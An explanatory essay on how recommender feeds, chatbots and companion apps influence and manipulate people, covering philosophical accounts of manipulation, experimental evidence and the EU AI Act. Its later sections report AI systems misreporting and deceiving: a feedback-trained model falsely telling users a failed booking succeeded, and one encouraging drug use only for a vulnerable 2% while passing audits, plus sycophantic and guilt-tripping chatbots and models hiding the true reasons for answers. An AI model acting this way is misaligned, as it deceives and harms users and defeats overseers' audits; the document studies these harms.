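# Manipulation by AI Systems: The Evidence, the Difficulty of Explaining It, and the EU AI Act

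## AI systems that influence people, and what it means to explain them

An AI system influences people when its output changes what they believe, choose or habitually do. Much of this influence is ordinary and welcome, as when a navigation app sends a driver round a traffic jam. Concern centres on systems whose operators want something from users that the users have not asked for and may not know about. Most of these systems are built on either recommender systems, which choose and order the posts, videos or products a person sees, or large language models, which learn from text to generate replies and are the basis of today's chatbots. The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, amended in July 2026), bans some of the influence they can exert as manipulation. Roughly, manipulation is influence that works by evading a person's judgement or exploiting a weakness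 in it, though philosophers and lawyers dispute the exact definition.

### Five systems and who sets their goals

The "For You" feed on X, the platform formerly called Twitter, is unusually well documented, because the company publishes much of the code behind it. Each time a user opens the feed, the software gathers candidate posts; Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the number at some 1,700 for the 2025 version. A model then estimates how likely this particular user is to do each of fifteen things with each post: like it, reply to it, linger over it, mute its author, report it and so on. The documentation that X (2026) released in May gives the formula that turns these estimates into a ranking:

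Final score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. After some corrections, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

The probabilities are forecasts that can be checked against the user's behaviour, while the weights reflect what the company wants more of. In the 2023 weights that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) records that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply's weight from 13.5 to 5.0. Two invented posts show how such a cut can change the ranking. Post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. Post B is more provocative, with a 5% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply. If a like weighs 0.5 and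 a reply 13.5, B scores 0.228 and A scores 0.168. If the reply's weight falls to 5.0 and the like's stays the same, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.100. The order changes even though the posts and the user are the same, and the user sees only a column of posts.

Ranking of this sort treats a reply or a long pause as a sign that the user wants more of the same. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested that assumption with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They asked each user about posts from the ranked feed and the newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked. Ziv Epstein and colleagues later compared the feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a questionnaire about personal values, and found that the feed was more likely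 to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). Engagement is probably never a platform's whole objective, though. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, quotes the observation that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", and X's filters against spam and violent content are consistent with that.

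A simple form of targeted advertising is a screen that estimates the age of passers-by and changes its advertisement to suit them, as pictured in the Rathenau Instituut's *What does manipulative AI mean for consumers?*. The advertiser sets the goal, usually a sale, and the software looks for the best match between message and audience. Online, it can use far more information about a customer than an ordinary shopkeeper could gather and use, including past clicks and purchases. People can generally recognise the result as an advertisement, but they don't see the versions shown to others or the reason they got this one. Dries Cuijpers of the Dutch consumer regulator ACM, whom the institute interviewed, thinks AI differs from older marketing in its scale and in how narrowly it can target people.

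A shopping chatbot can advertise products while appearing to give ordinary advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 ebook readers picked a book from a real catalogue. The researchers, acting as the retailer, randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. In one version, they instructed a chatbot's language model to steer shoppers towards those books. The model was following a written instruction that shoppers could not see, not maximising a score. Shoppers saw a friendly conversation and a row of suggested books, with no label on the sponsored ones. In that version, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher.

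Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell friendship, romance or emotional support. Most make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so the company gains when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when the user says goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user, the app answered the farewell with guilt, a curiosity hook or a similar tactic ("You're leaving already?"). To the user, this reads like a friend's reluctance. Outside auditors cannot tell whether a designer wrote such lines into the app's instructions or the model learned to produce them in training.

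The last case is a chatbot that a campaign group has instructed to argue for a policy, such as a congestion charge. The group sets the goal, and the model pursues it much as it would any other instruction, using whatever arguments its training has made it good at producing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. If the website names the group and its aim, visitors can treat the conversation as advocacy. If the same instruction is hidden in a general-purpose assistant, it becomes covert steering, which is influence towards a goal that the person has not been told about, even if the arguments are good and word for word the same.

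Sometimes an AI system influences people without anyone having set that goal. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to flatter its users and echo their views, which researchers call sycophancy. Cuijpers makes a similar point about self-learning marketing software that ends up misleading customers without anyone intending it. He approves of consumer law's focus mainly on the effect, since a company could otherwise avoid responsibility by blaming its algorithm.

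### Beliefs, choices and habits

These systems influence different things. The policy chatbot is designed to change a belief, the shopping chatbot a single choice, and the companion app a habit (how long and how often someone uses it). An advertisement may be designed to change any of these. A feed tends to affect several at once, whether or not its designers intended it to.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured both beliefs and habits. In the summer of 2023, the researchers assigned American users of X to either the ranked feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, seven weeks on the ranked one shifted some political opinions in a conservative direction, increased use of the platform, and raised the share who followed conservative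 accounts by 3.7 percentage points. Party allegiance did not measurably change. The effect on following may be the most durable, because users kept following the accounts after the algorithm was turned off, and posts from those accounts can continue to influence their beliefs.

An effect on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Someone may buy the promoted book without coming to think it is better, or spend an extra hour on X without changing any opinions.

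### Explaining the output and explaining the influence

Suppose a user of X asks why a particular post was at the top of her feed. An explanation of that output would describe the system: the model predicted that she would reply, replies carry a certain weight, and the post's total score was higher than that of other posts. Suppose she asks instead whether a year of such posts has made her more hostile to immigration, and how. An explanation of the influence would have to describe her as well as the software: what she thought before, which posts she took in, and what she would have read otherwise.

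Explaining an AI system's output is difficult. Bekavac and Mayer traced the code that X released in 2025 backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points at which it depended on a model, list or setting that X had withheld. All 30 ranking weights were set to a default of 0.0, so an outsider could learn which reactions the system predicted but not which of them raised a post's ranking. X has since published weights. The predictions themselves still come from a neural network that works from the user's history, without hand-written rules of relevance, so saying that the model expected a user to reply doesn't explain why it expected that. Explaining the feed's effect on the user is harder still, because the code, weights and logs exist somewhere in the company, but there is no record of what the user would have believed without the feed.

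Official concern about opaque AI often focuses on a system's output. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview justifies the law partly by noting that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision, and gives hiring and public benefits as examples. Unlike a rejected job applicant, a shopper whom a chatbot has steered to a sponsored book may not realize there is anything to explain.

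Shoppers, regulators and developers need these explanations for different purposes. The shopper could use an explanation of the output to change a setting or make a complaint, but to decide whether she stands by her choice, she needs to know how the conversation influenced her. Regulators can already require the largest platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommender systems under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. These explanations help regulators find the design decision responsible for a harm. To show that this design decision changed people's choices, regulators need evidence of the influence, usually about many people. Developers can use an explanation of the output to debug the system, and an explanation of the influence to learn whether the product has unintended effects, such as a sycophantic chatbot influencing its users' opinions.

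### High stakes without being "high-risk"

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels. The first is prohibited uses, which cover nine practices. The European Commission lists harmful manipulation and deception first and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities second. The second level is high-risk uses, which the Act permits under strict duties, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and running safety components in critical infrastructure. The third level carries only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. All other uses are classed as minimal or no risk. The Act adds no special duties for them, although consumer, data protection and platform law still apply. The levels can overlap. A high-risk system may also be subject to transparency duties, and using a system from any level for a prohibited practice is illegal.

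The stakes of manipulation are high because people can lose money, health or control over their own decisions, and one system can reach millions of them. But the Act reserves the term "high-risk" for a list of uses, and most systems that influence people are not on it, except those meant to sway elections. The provider of a shopping chatbot or a companion app will typically owe users transparency, and the provider of a feed may owe them nothing under the Act, unless the system's conduct is bad enough to fall under the ban. When the Act was still a draft, Cuijpers called influence "one of the most high-risk AI applications in the customer journey", observed that marketing AI fell into the two lowest risk levels, and doubted that it belonged there.

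### How to read an experiment

Whether a system changed someone's mind depends on what that person would have thought without it, which nobody can observe once the person has used it. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by comparing groups. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a feed. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If the groups then differ by more than chance would readily produce, the feed is the likely cause. If the researchers had only compared people who choose the ranked feed with people who avoid it, they could not have separated the feed's effect from the differences that led people to choose it.

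Of the 4,965 participants who finished the study, about 85% reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers compared everyone by assigned feed, including those who didn't keep to it, because people who abandon a feed may differ from those who stay. This usually makes the estimate somewhat smaller than the effect of actually using the feed.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers report the difference in percentage points. Among about 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed before the study, 25.2% of those switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, was 5.5 percentage points. The same difference is a relative increase of 28%, which sounds much larger and is often the only figure in a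 headline. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the feed had some effect on this opinion, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

Many outcomes are scales, and a shift of 0.3 on a five-point scale is hard to compare with a shift of four degrees on a hundred-degree "thermometer" of feelings towards a party. Researchers therefore divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary:

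Standardised effect = (average with the system − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions on policy and current political news into one index, and switching the algorithm on moved it by 0.12 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Milli and colleagues found a larger figure, 0.47 standard deviations, for the anger expressed in posts that Twitter's algorithm selected, which corresponds to about the 68th percentile. But their figure measures what people saw rather than what they thought afterwards, so comparing it with the 0.12 is weak evidence of which platform or period was more persuasive.

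Percentage points and standard deviations can be converted into each other for yes-or-no outcomes, where the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) and p is the share answering yes. A rise of five percentage points from a starting share of 50% is 0.10 standard deviations. The same rise from a starting share of 5% is 0.23, because the standard deviation is smaller when few people answer yes.

The size of an effect depends on what it is compared with. Salvi and colleagues also tested a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of the shoppers who used it chose one. The persuading chatbot's rate of 61.2% was 38.8 points higher than the search page's and 34.4 points higher than the neutral chatbot's. The second difference is the better guide to the effect of the persuasion itself. Both differences are averages. Of every hundred shoppers who used the persuading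 chatbot, about 61 chose a sponsored book, and the neutral chatbot's rate suggests that about 27 would have done so anyway, but we cannot tell from the experiment which of the 61 they were.

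## When influence becomes manipulation

In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuading chatbot led about 34 more shoppers in every hundred to a sponsored book than the neutral chatbot did. That number would be the same whether the chatbot gave those shoppers good reasons or played on their weaknesses. To tell the two apart, we need a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have several. They usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. They also agree on many examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making people doubt their own judgement. What these have in common is harder to identify, since some deceive people and others wear them down.

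### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberately hidden influence on someone's decisions, which usually exploits a weakness in how people decide. It gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work later. If she argues that summer shoppers stay out late, or offers overtime pay, she persuades them. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them. In both cases they know what she is doing and can decide accordingly. But if she makes them believe she can sack them when she can't, she manipulates them, because they misunderstand how she is influencing them. AI researchers still use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

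The best argument for the account compares two cases about a woman who loves martinis but should not drink. In the first, her friends put fine martinis in front of her and she gives in. In the second, friends who know she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She stays sober and never learns of the plan. Although the articles lead her to the better choice, she would feel manipulated by them if she found out. With the martinis, she could see the temptation for what it was and weigh it like any other consideration.

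The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them to avoid manipulating smokers. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The case would be different if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers.

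The standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) takes an example from Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. His tactic is obvious, but she still cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip isn't manipulation. In their view, either the daughter could not resist the guilt, which makes it coercion, or she could have resisted it and acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it excludes one of the most familiar examples of manipulation.

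Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden to count, a buyer who sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride makes the manipulation disappear, although the salesman has done nothing differently. Governments would also be tempted to train the public to spot tricks rather than act against the people who use them. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection with the term "manipulative practices", which they use for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A practice can therefore be manipulative even if a particular target sees through it.

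### Bypassing or subverting reason

According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), the dominant view among philosophers is that manipulators bypass or subvert a person's capacity to reason. Brainwashing is the clearest case of bypassing, because the victim's reasoning plays no part in it. Subversion is more common. For example, officials who frighten the public before introducing a security bill make it harder for people to judge the bill. A doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment can tell her that 10% of patients die instead of saying that 90% survive. The fact is the same, but his wording may lead her to a decision that conflicts with her own values.

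Gorin rejects the view because people can manipulate with sound arguments. In his example, Jacques believes that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. A cousin who stands to inherit his money gives him the best available arguments for atheism, and after careful reflection Jacques kills himself. The cousin did nothing to impair his reasoning. A defender of the view could reply that reason is supposed to connect people with the reasons they really have, and that Jacques had no good reason to die. That reply does not work for a case in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, where a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. Her voters reason well and reach a sensible conclusion, but Klenk still thinks she manipulated them. The example is less persuasive to readers who think she was only insincere.

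A definition of manipulation that covers every non-rational influence is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would include dressing up for a job interview.

### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. A desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters most in the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting, which requires neither secrecy nor lying. Suppose Jill is worried about layoffs at work. While she and Jack are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to hold out. Her worry is reasonable, but it has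 nothing to do with which family they should visit.

The standard here is the manipulator's own idea of what people should believe, want or feel. So an alarmist who spreads a fear he sincerely shares is not manipulating anyone, however wrong he is. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which he would count as a manipulator.

Peer pressure is a problem for this account. Klenk describes a student who hates drinking but joins in to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house. It is hard to say which of his beliefs, desires or emotions is faulty. Under Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025), pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Noggle's own Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether this will convince people. The student may have correctly judged that keeping the room was worth the drinking,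 in which case he did not act against his better judgement.

### Careless influence

Klenk looks at why the influencer chose a particular method. On his account, I manipulate you if I want you to do, think or feel something and don't care whether my method reveals any reasons you may have for it. I need not want to harm you or hide anything. His example is the push messages from the meditation app Headspace. They are manipulative if the designers chose them to increase use of the app and would have done so even if the messages revealed no reason to meditate, but not if the designers chose them because they show users a reason to pause.

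Klenk's test covers the father, the doctor and the politician, but it also covers much else, including parents who distract a toddler and much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not wrong by definition. "Manipulative" then stops being a criticism, though most people use the word as one. A regulator could use his test to find cases worth examining but would need a further criterion to decide which to ban. The European Commission has made its own distinction between manipulation and lawful persuasion.

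### Four features of manipulation by AI

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) focus mainly on systems that manipulate without their designers intending it. They think any definition of manipulation will draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and they ask how to establish each one.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. A diagram of causes is one way to check for this. For example, a feed's choice of posts affects the user's state of mind, which affects how long she stays, and training rewards longer stays. If a path from the system's actions to its reward runs through her state of mind, the system has an incentive to change her state of mind. The incentive may be stronger when training rewards behaviour over months, because no feed can make someone addicted with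 a single post. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, so having one doesn't prove that it manipulates people.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them about this is unreliable because users misunderstand the software, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies this framework to the law's wording, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

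Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition of harm, under which a system harms a person if that person would have been better off overall had the system not acted. Applying this definition requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

Intent is the most awkward of the four. Hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense requires someone who means to hide it, and Noggle's trickery requires someone who attempts it. Engineers who train a feed to maximise viewing time may intend nothing more. Carroll and colleagues would attribute intent to the system itself if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also cite a more detailed test by Henry Ashton, one of the paper's co-authors: the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited. A ranking model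 has other posts to show, and long viewing counts in its favour. But it may represent nothing about a user's distress when it predicts that she will linger. To find out, researchers would have to reconstruct what the model represents from its internal numbers, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Another test for intent treats the system as a black box. Researchers change how its actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. A feed that a company keeps retraining on viewing time would probably pass, though this seems a weak form of intent.

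A definition of manipulation that ignores intent altogether would include accidents. A system that tries out posts at random will occasionally do something covert, harmful and rewarding, and Carroll and colleagues think it too lax to call that manipulation. It may be better to look at the people responsible for the system. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that, to be manipulative, a person need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests similarly that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

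### One feed under each account

Suppose a company trains a feed to maximise viewing time, and the feed learns that one user, Anna, stays longest when it shows her posts about house fires and missing children. The posts are true. No engineer chose the subject or knows about the pattern. Anna knows that software ranks her feed, but not that her distress keeps her there, and most nights she goes to bed an hour later than she meant to. Something like this may already happen. Carroll and colleagues think the spread of angry posts and clickbait is consistent with recommender systems learning to exploit such content, and note that companies have had to deliberately push both down the rankings.

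On the hidden-influence account, the feed does not manipulate Anna, because nobody meant to hide anything. It would be manipulation if an engineer discovered the pattern and the company quietly kept it, though not if Anna worked it out herself and kept scrolling. Susser and colleagues take a similar view of Uber lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, because drivers may feel pressured but can see what is happening.

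The feed subverts Anna's reason if alarm overrides her judgement that she should sleep, but not if she reads on because she wants to know about fires nearby. Many defenders of this view add that a manipulator must act intentionally. By that standard, the feed does not manipulate Anna, because it has no intent.

Noggle's account describes what goes wrong particularly well. Rare dangers fill Anna's attention, and she stays up against her own better judgement. But his 1996 definition requires someone to try to lead her astray, and nobody did. The Mistake Account, at least as the encyclopedia summarises it, requires only that the influence work by inducing a mistake, so the feed would more readily count as manipulative under that account.

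On Klenk's account, the company manipulates her because it wanted her to keep watching and chose a method for its effect on viewing time, whether or not the posts gave her any reason to watch. The four features don't settle whether this is manipulation. The incentive is clear and the influence is fairly covert, but the system's intent is uncertain and the harm depends on what the outcome is compared with.

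The accounts differ mainly on whether manipulation requires intent. If it does, a company can avoid the charge by knowing little about what its system has learned. This is a good reason to prefer a standard of carelessness for systems that learn, even if that standard needs a separate test for which cases are serious.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Anna's lost sleep is an outcome harm, meaning a bad result of the influence. If manipulating her was wrong regardless of the result, she also suffered a process harm. Either harm can occur without the other. The friends who posted articles about calories interfered with the drinker's decision but did her good, while an honest adviser can lose a client's savings without manipulating anyone.

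In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) consider being manipulated a deeper harm than any financial loss, because it threatens people's autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss objects that manipulators usually leave the choice to their victims, and that some manipulation, as in courtship, is benign or even valuable. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right.

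Still, whether manipulation is wrong does not seem to depend only on its results. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would forgive the friend, but would also think it better to have helped her without manipulation. If only the outcome mattered, they would have no reason to prefer the honest method.

The two harms require different evidence. To measure Anna's outcome harm, researchers must decide whether to compare her feed with a chronological one, a competitor's or no social media at all. Carroll and colleagues stress that such choices involve value judgements. To establish process harm, researchers must show how the influence worked, even if nothing bad followed. Google DeepMind has tried to measure both harms in experiments.

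### What an explanation would have to reveal

If Anna asks whether the feed manipulated her, what she needs to know depends on the account.

| Account | What the explanation would have to reveal |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | What the feed was doing that she could not reasonably have guessed, and whether anyone meant to conceal it |
| Bypassed or subverted reason | Whether she weighed the posts or reacted in a way that overrode her judgement |
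| Trickery | Which belief, desire or emotion went wrong, by what standard, and whether anyone was trying to cause this |
| Careless influence | Why the company chose this way of ranking, and whether it cared if the posts gave her reasons to watch |
| Carroll and colleagues' four features | What training rewarded, whether the system adapts to keep its influence, what she understood, and how she would have fared otherwise |

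Company emails and test results could show why the designers chose viewing time as the goal, but not whether Anna was weighing the news or merely reacting to it at one in the morning, which she may not know herself.

Even a complete explanation might not free a person from an influence. Klenk imagines a marketing expert who understands exactly why she sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She had not planned to have children, but she begins to have doubts anyway.

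## Why the influence is hard to explain to the person affected

Klenk's marketing expert at least understands how the advertisements affect her. Most people never reach that understanding of an AI system's influence on them, because a correct account of it is hard to produce. The usual methods describe the system but not the person. There may be no written plan behind the system's behaviour, and neither the model's nor the person's account of what influenced them is reliable.

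### What explanation methods measure

SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, divides the difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction among the model's inputs. It calculates each input's share by adding that input to different combinations of the others and averaging the changes in the prediction. Suppose a feed's model predicts a 30% chance that a user will reply to a post, and its average prediction is 5%. SHAP might attribute 15 of the 25 percentage points to her earlier replies to the same author, 7 to the topic and 3 to the time of day.

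The feed's influence on her is a different subtraction:

Influence = what she thought or did with the feed − what she would have thought or done without it

The model doesn't contain what the person did after getting the message or what they would have done without it. The company's logs record at most part of what the person did, such as a click or a purchase. Some marketing software predicts the difference a message will make, a technique known as uplift modelling. It estimates this by comparing groups of similar customers who did and did not get the message, so its figure for any one customer is still a group average.

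Counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input that would have changed the result, sound closer to what the affected person needs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and has saved the money. If the bank's model is complex, either assumption can be false, and she could not tell this from the explanation. SHAP has a similar weakness, because with a complex model its shares can change a lot after a small change in the input. Günther and colleagues want providers to attach a card to each explanation stating which conclusions the explanation supports.

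Such a card would help the loan applicant because the model made the decision she wants to understand. In the bookshop experiment, the shopper made the decision herself, so even a careful examination of the chatbot would not show how she reached it.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

If a retailer instructs a chatbot to push certain books, an investigator with access can find the instruction. Training on user feedback can produce manipulation without any such instruction. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After every round, the researchers adjusted the model to make well-rated replies more likely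 and badly rated ones less likely.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message the user could not see. Without anyone asking it to, the model learned to tell users the booking had gone through, because they reacted badly to hearing about errors. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but learned, again without being asked, to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

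In another setting, which resembled therapy, every simulated user at first rewarded the model for encouraging a bad habit such as drug use. When such users were reduced to 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged the habit only with them and gave everyone else sensible advice. An auditor posing as a typical user would have found nothing wrong, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. If one of the 2% asked for an explanation, they could therefore be told, correctly, that the system gives good advice to nearly everyone, without learning that it had treated them differently.

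These users were simulated, and the researchers decided what the users would reward. Later work is closer to commercial practice, though it still relies heavily on simulation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, while instructing the models to stay truthful. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, but the increases were often small in absolute terms. For example, misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. On social media, one model's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other's fell. In 56% of 925 comparisons, real people preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the untrained version's.

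OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a widely used product. An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days. Its published rules for the model explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so anyone who used the company's stated goals to explain the chatbot's behaviour would have reached the opposite of the correct conclusion. Even with full access to the system, OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" of the cause.

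Some companies train directly on signs that people will keep talking. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of Meta's models predicts whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Meta used that prediction to help select replies for training, although the preferences of paid annotators counted for more. In week-long tests, the best new version increased the depth of engagement by 19.4%. This doesn't show that the characters manipulated anyone, since people also continue conversations they enjoy. But if a user asks why a character said something that kept her up until two in the morning, the most accurate answer available may be that similar replies had kept other people talking.

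### The model's account of its reasons

Someone using a chatbot can at least ask it why it said something. Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it describes what caused the answer. They test this by deliberately introducing an influence on the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. The earlier Anthropic study that Young extended had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Faithfulness therefore depends heavily on the model. It also depends on the type of hint. Models were least likely to acknowledge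 hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by a professor's opinion (53.9%). Both matter for manipulation because sycophantic chatbots give way to this kind of pressure.

The person affected usually reads only the model's answer, not its reasoning. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. These figures come from a crude search for keywords such as "professor". Reasoning also tends to be much longer than an answer, so keywords are more likely to appear there, and the true gap may be smaller. Still, the answer alone mentioned the hint in only 48 cases.

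Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. This cut the share of lists that included Einstein, or his equivalent on other lists, from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model. When asked why the name was missing, the three models gave the planted reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases. When the planted reason was a hatred of humans, the figures fell to 1%, 5% and 18%. Models that didn't give the planted reason typically gave a respectable but unrelated one, such as covering a range of fields.

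Planting a thought is an artificial test, and models are better at identifying causes that are openly stated. When the instruction appeared in the user's message instead, the models correctly attributed the omission to the user's request. A retailer's hidden instruction probably falls between a planted thought and an open request, and the retailer can also tell the model not to mention it.

There is evidence that a model's written reasoning can affect its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that deleting one step of the reasoning changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, but made little difference for most general-purpose models. But reasoning that affects the answer can still be incomplete. A bookshop chatbot might choose a book partly by working through a shopper's taste in plots and partly because the title is sponsored,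 then mention only the shopper's taste.

Training can make the influence harder to explain. The model that Williams and colleagues had trained to encourage bad habits almost always justified this in its reasoning as good for the user, so a user who read that reasoning would have seen what looked like concern for her welfare. Most people cannot read a model's reasoning anyway. Hao and colleagues left closed commercial models out of their study because the companies do not publish the models' reasoning.

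### The person's account of her reasons

Psychologists have doubted that people are the best judges of what influenced their choices since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know* in 1977. In one of their experiments, 52 people in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

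Another experiment in the same paper is closer to advertising. Students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind. For instance, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make them think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. Across several such cues, the frequency of the intended answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

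Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their own choices. They infer a plausible reason, much as a stranger would, and report that. The inference can be right when the real cause is obvious, but it fails when few people would think of the cause, and covert steering relies on causes of that kind.

The stockings experiment is weaker than its fame suggests, though the detergent experiment does not share its problem. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that people probably examined the stockings from left to right and may have preferred the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse than the others. If so, they were right to deny that position itself mattered to them.

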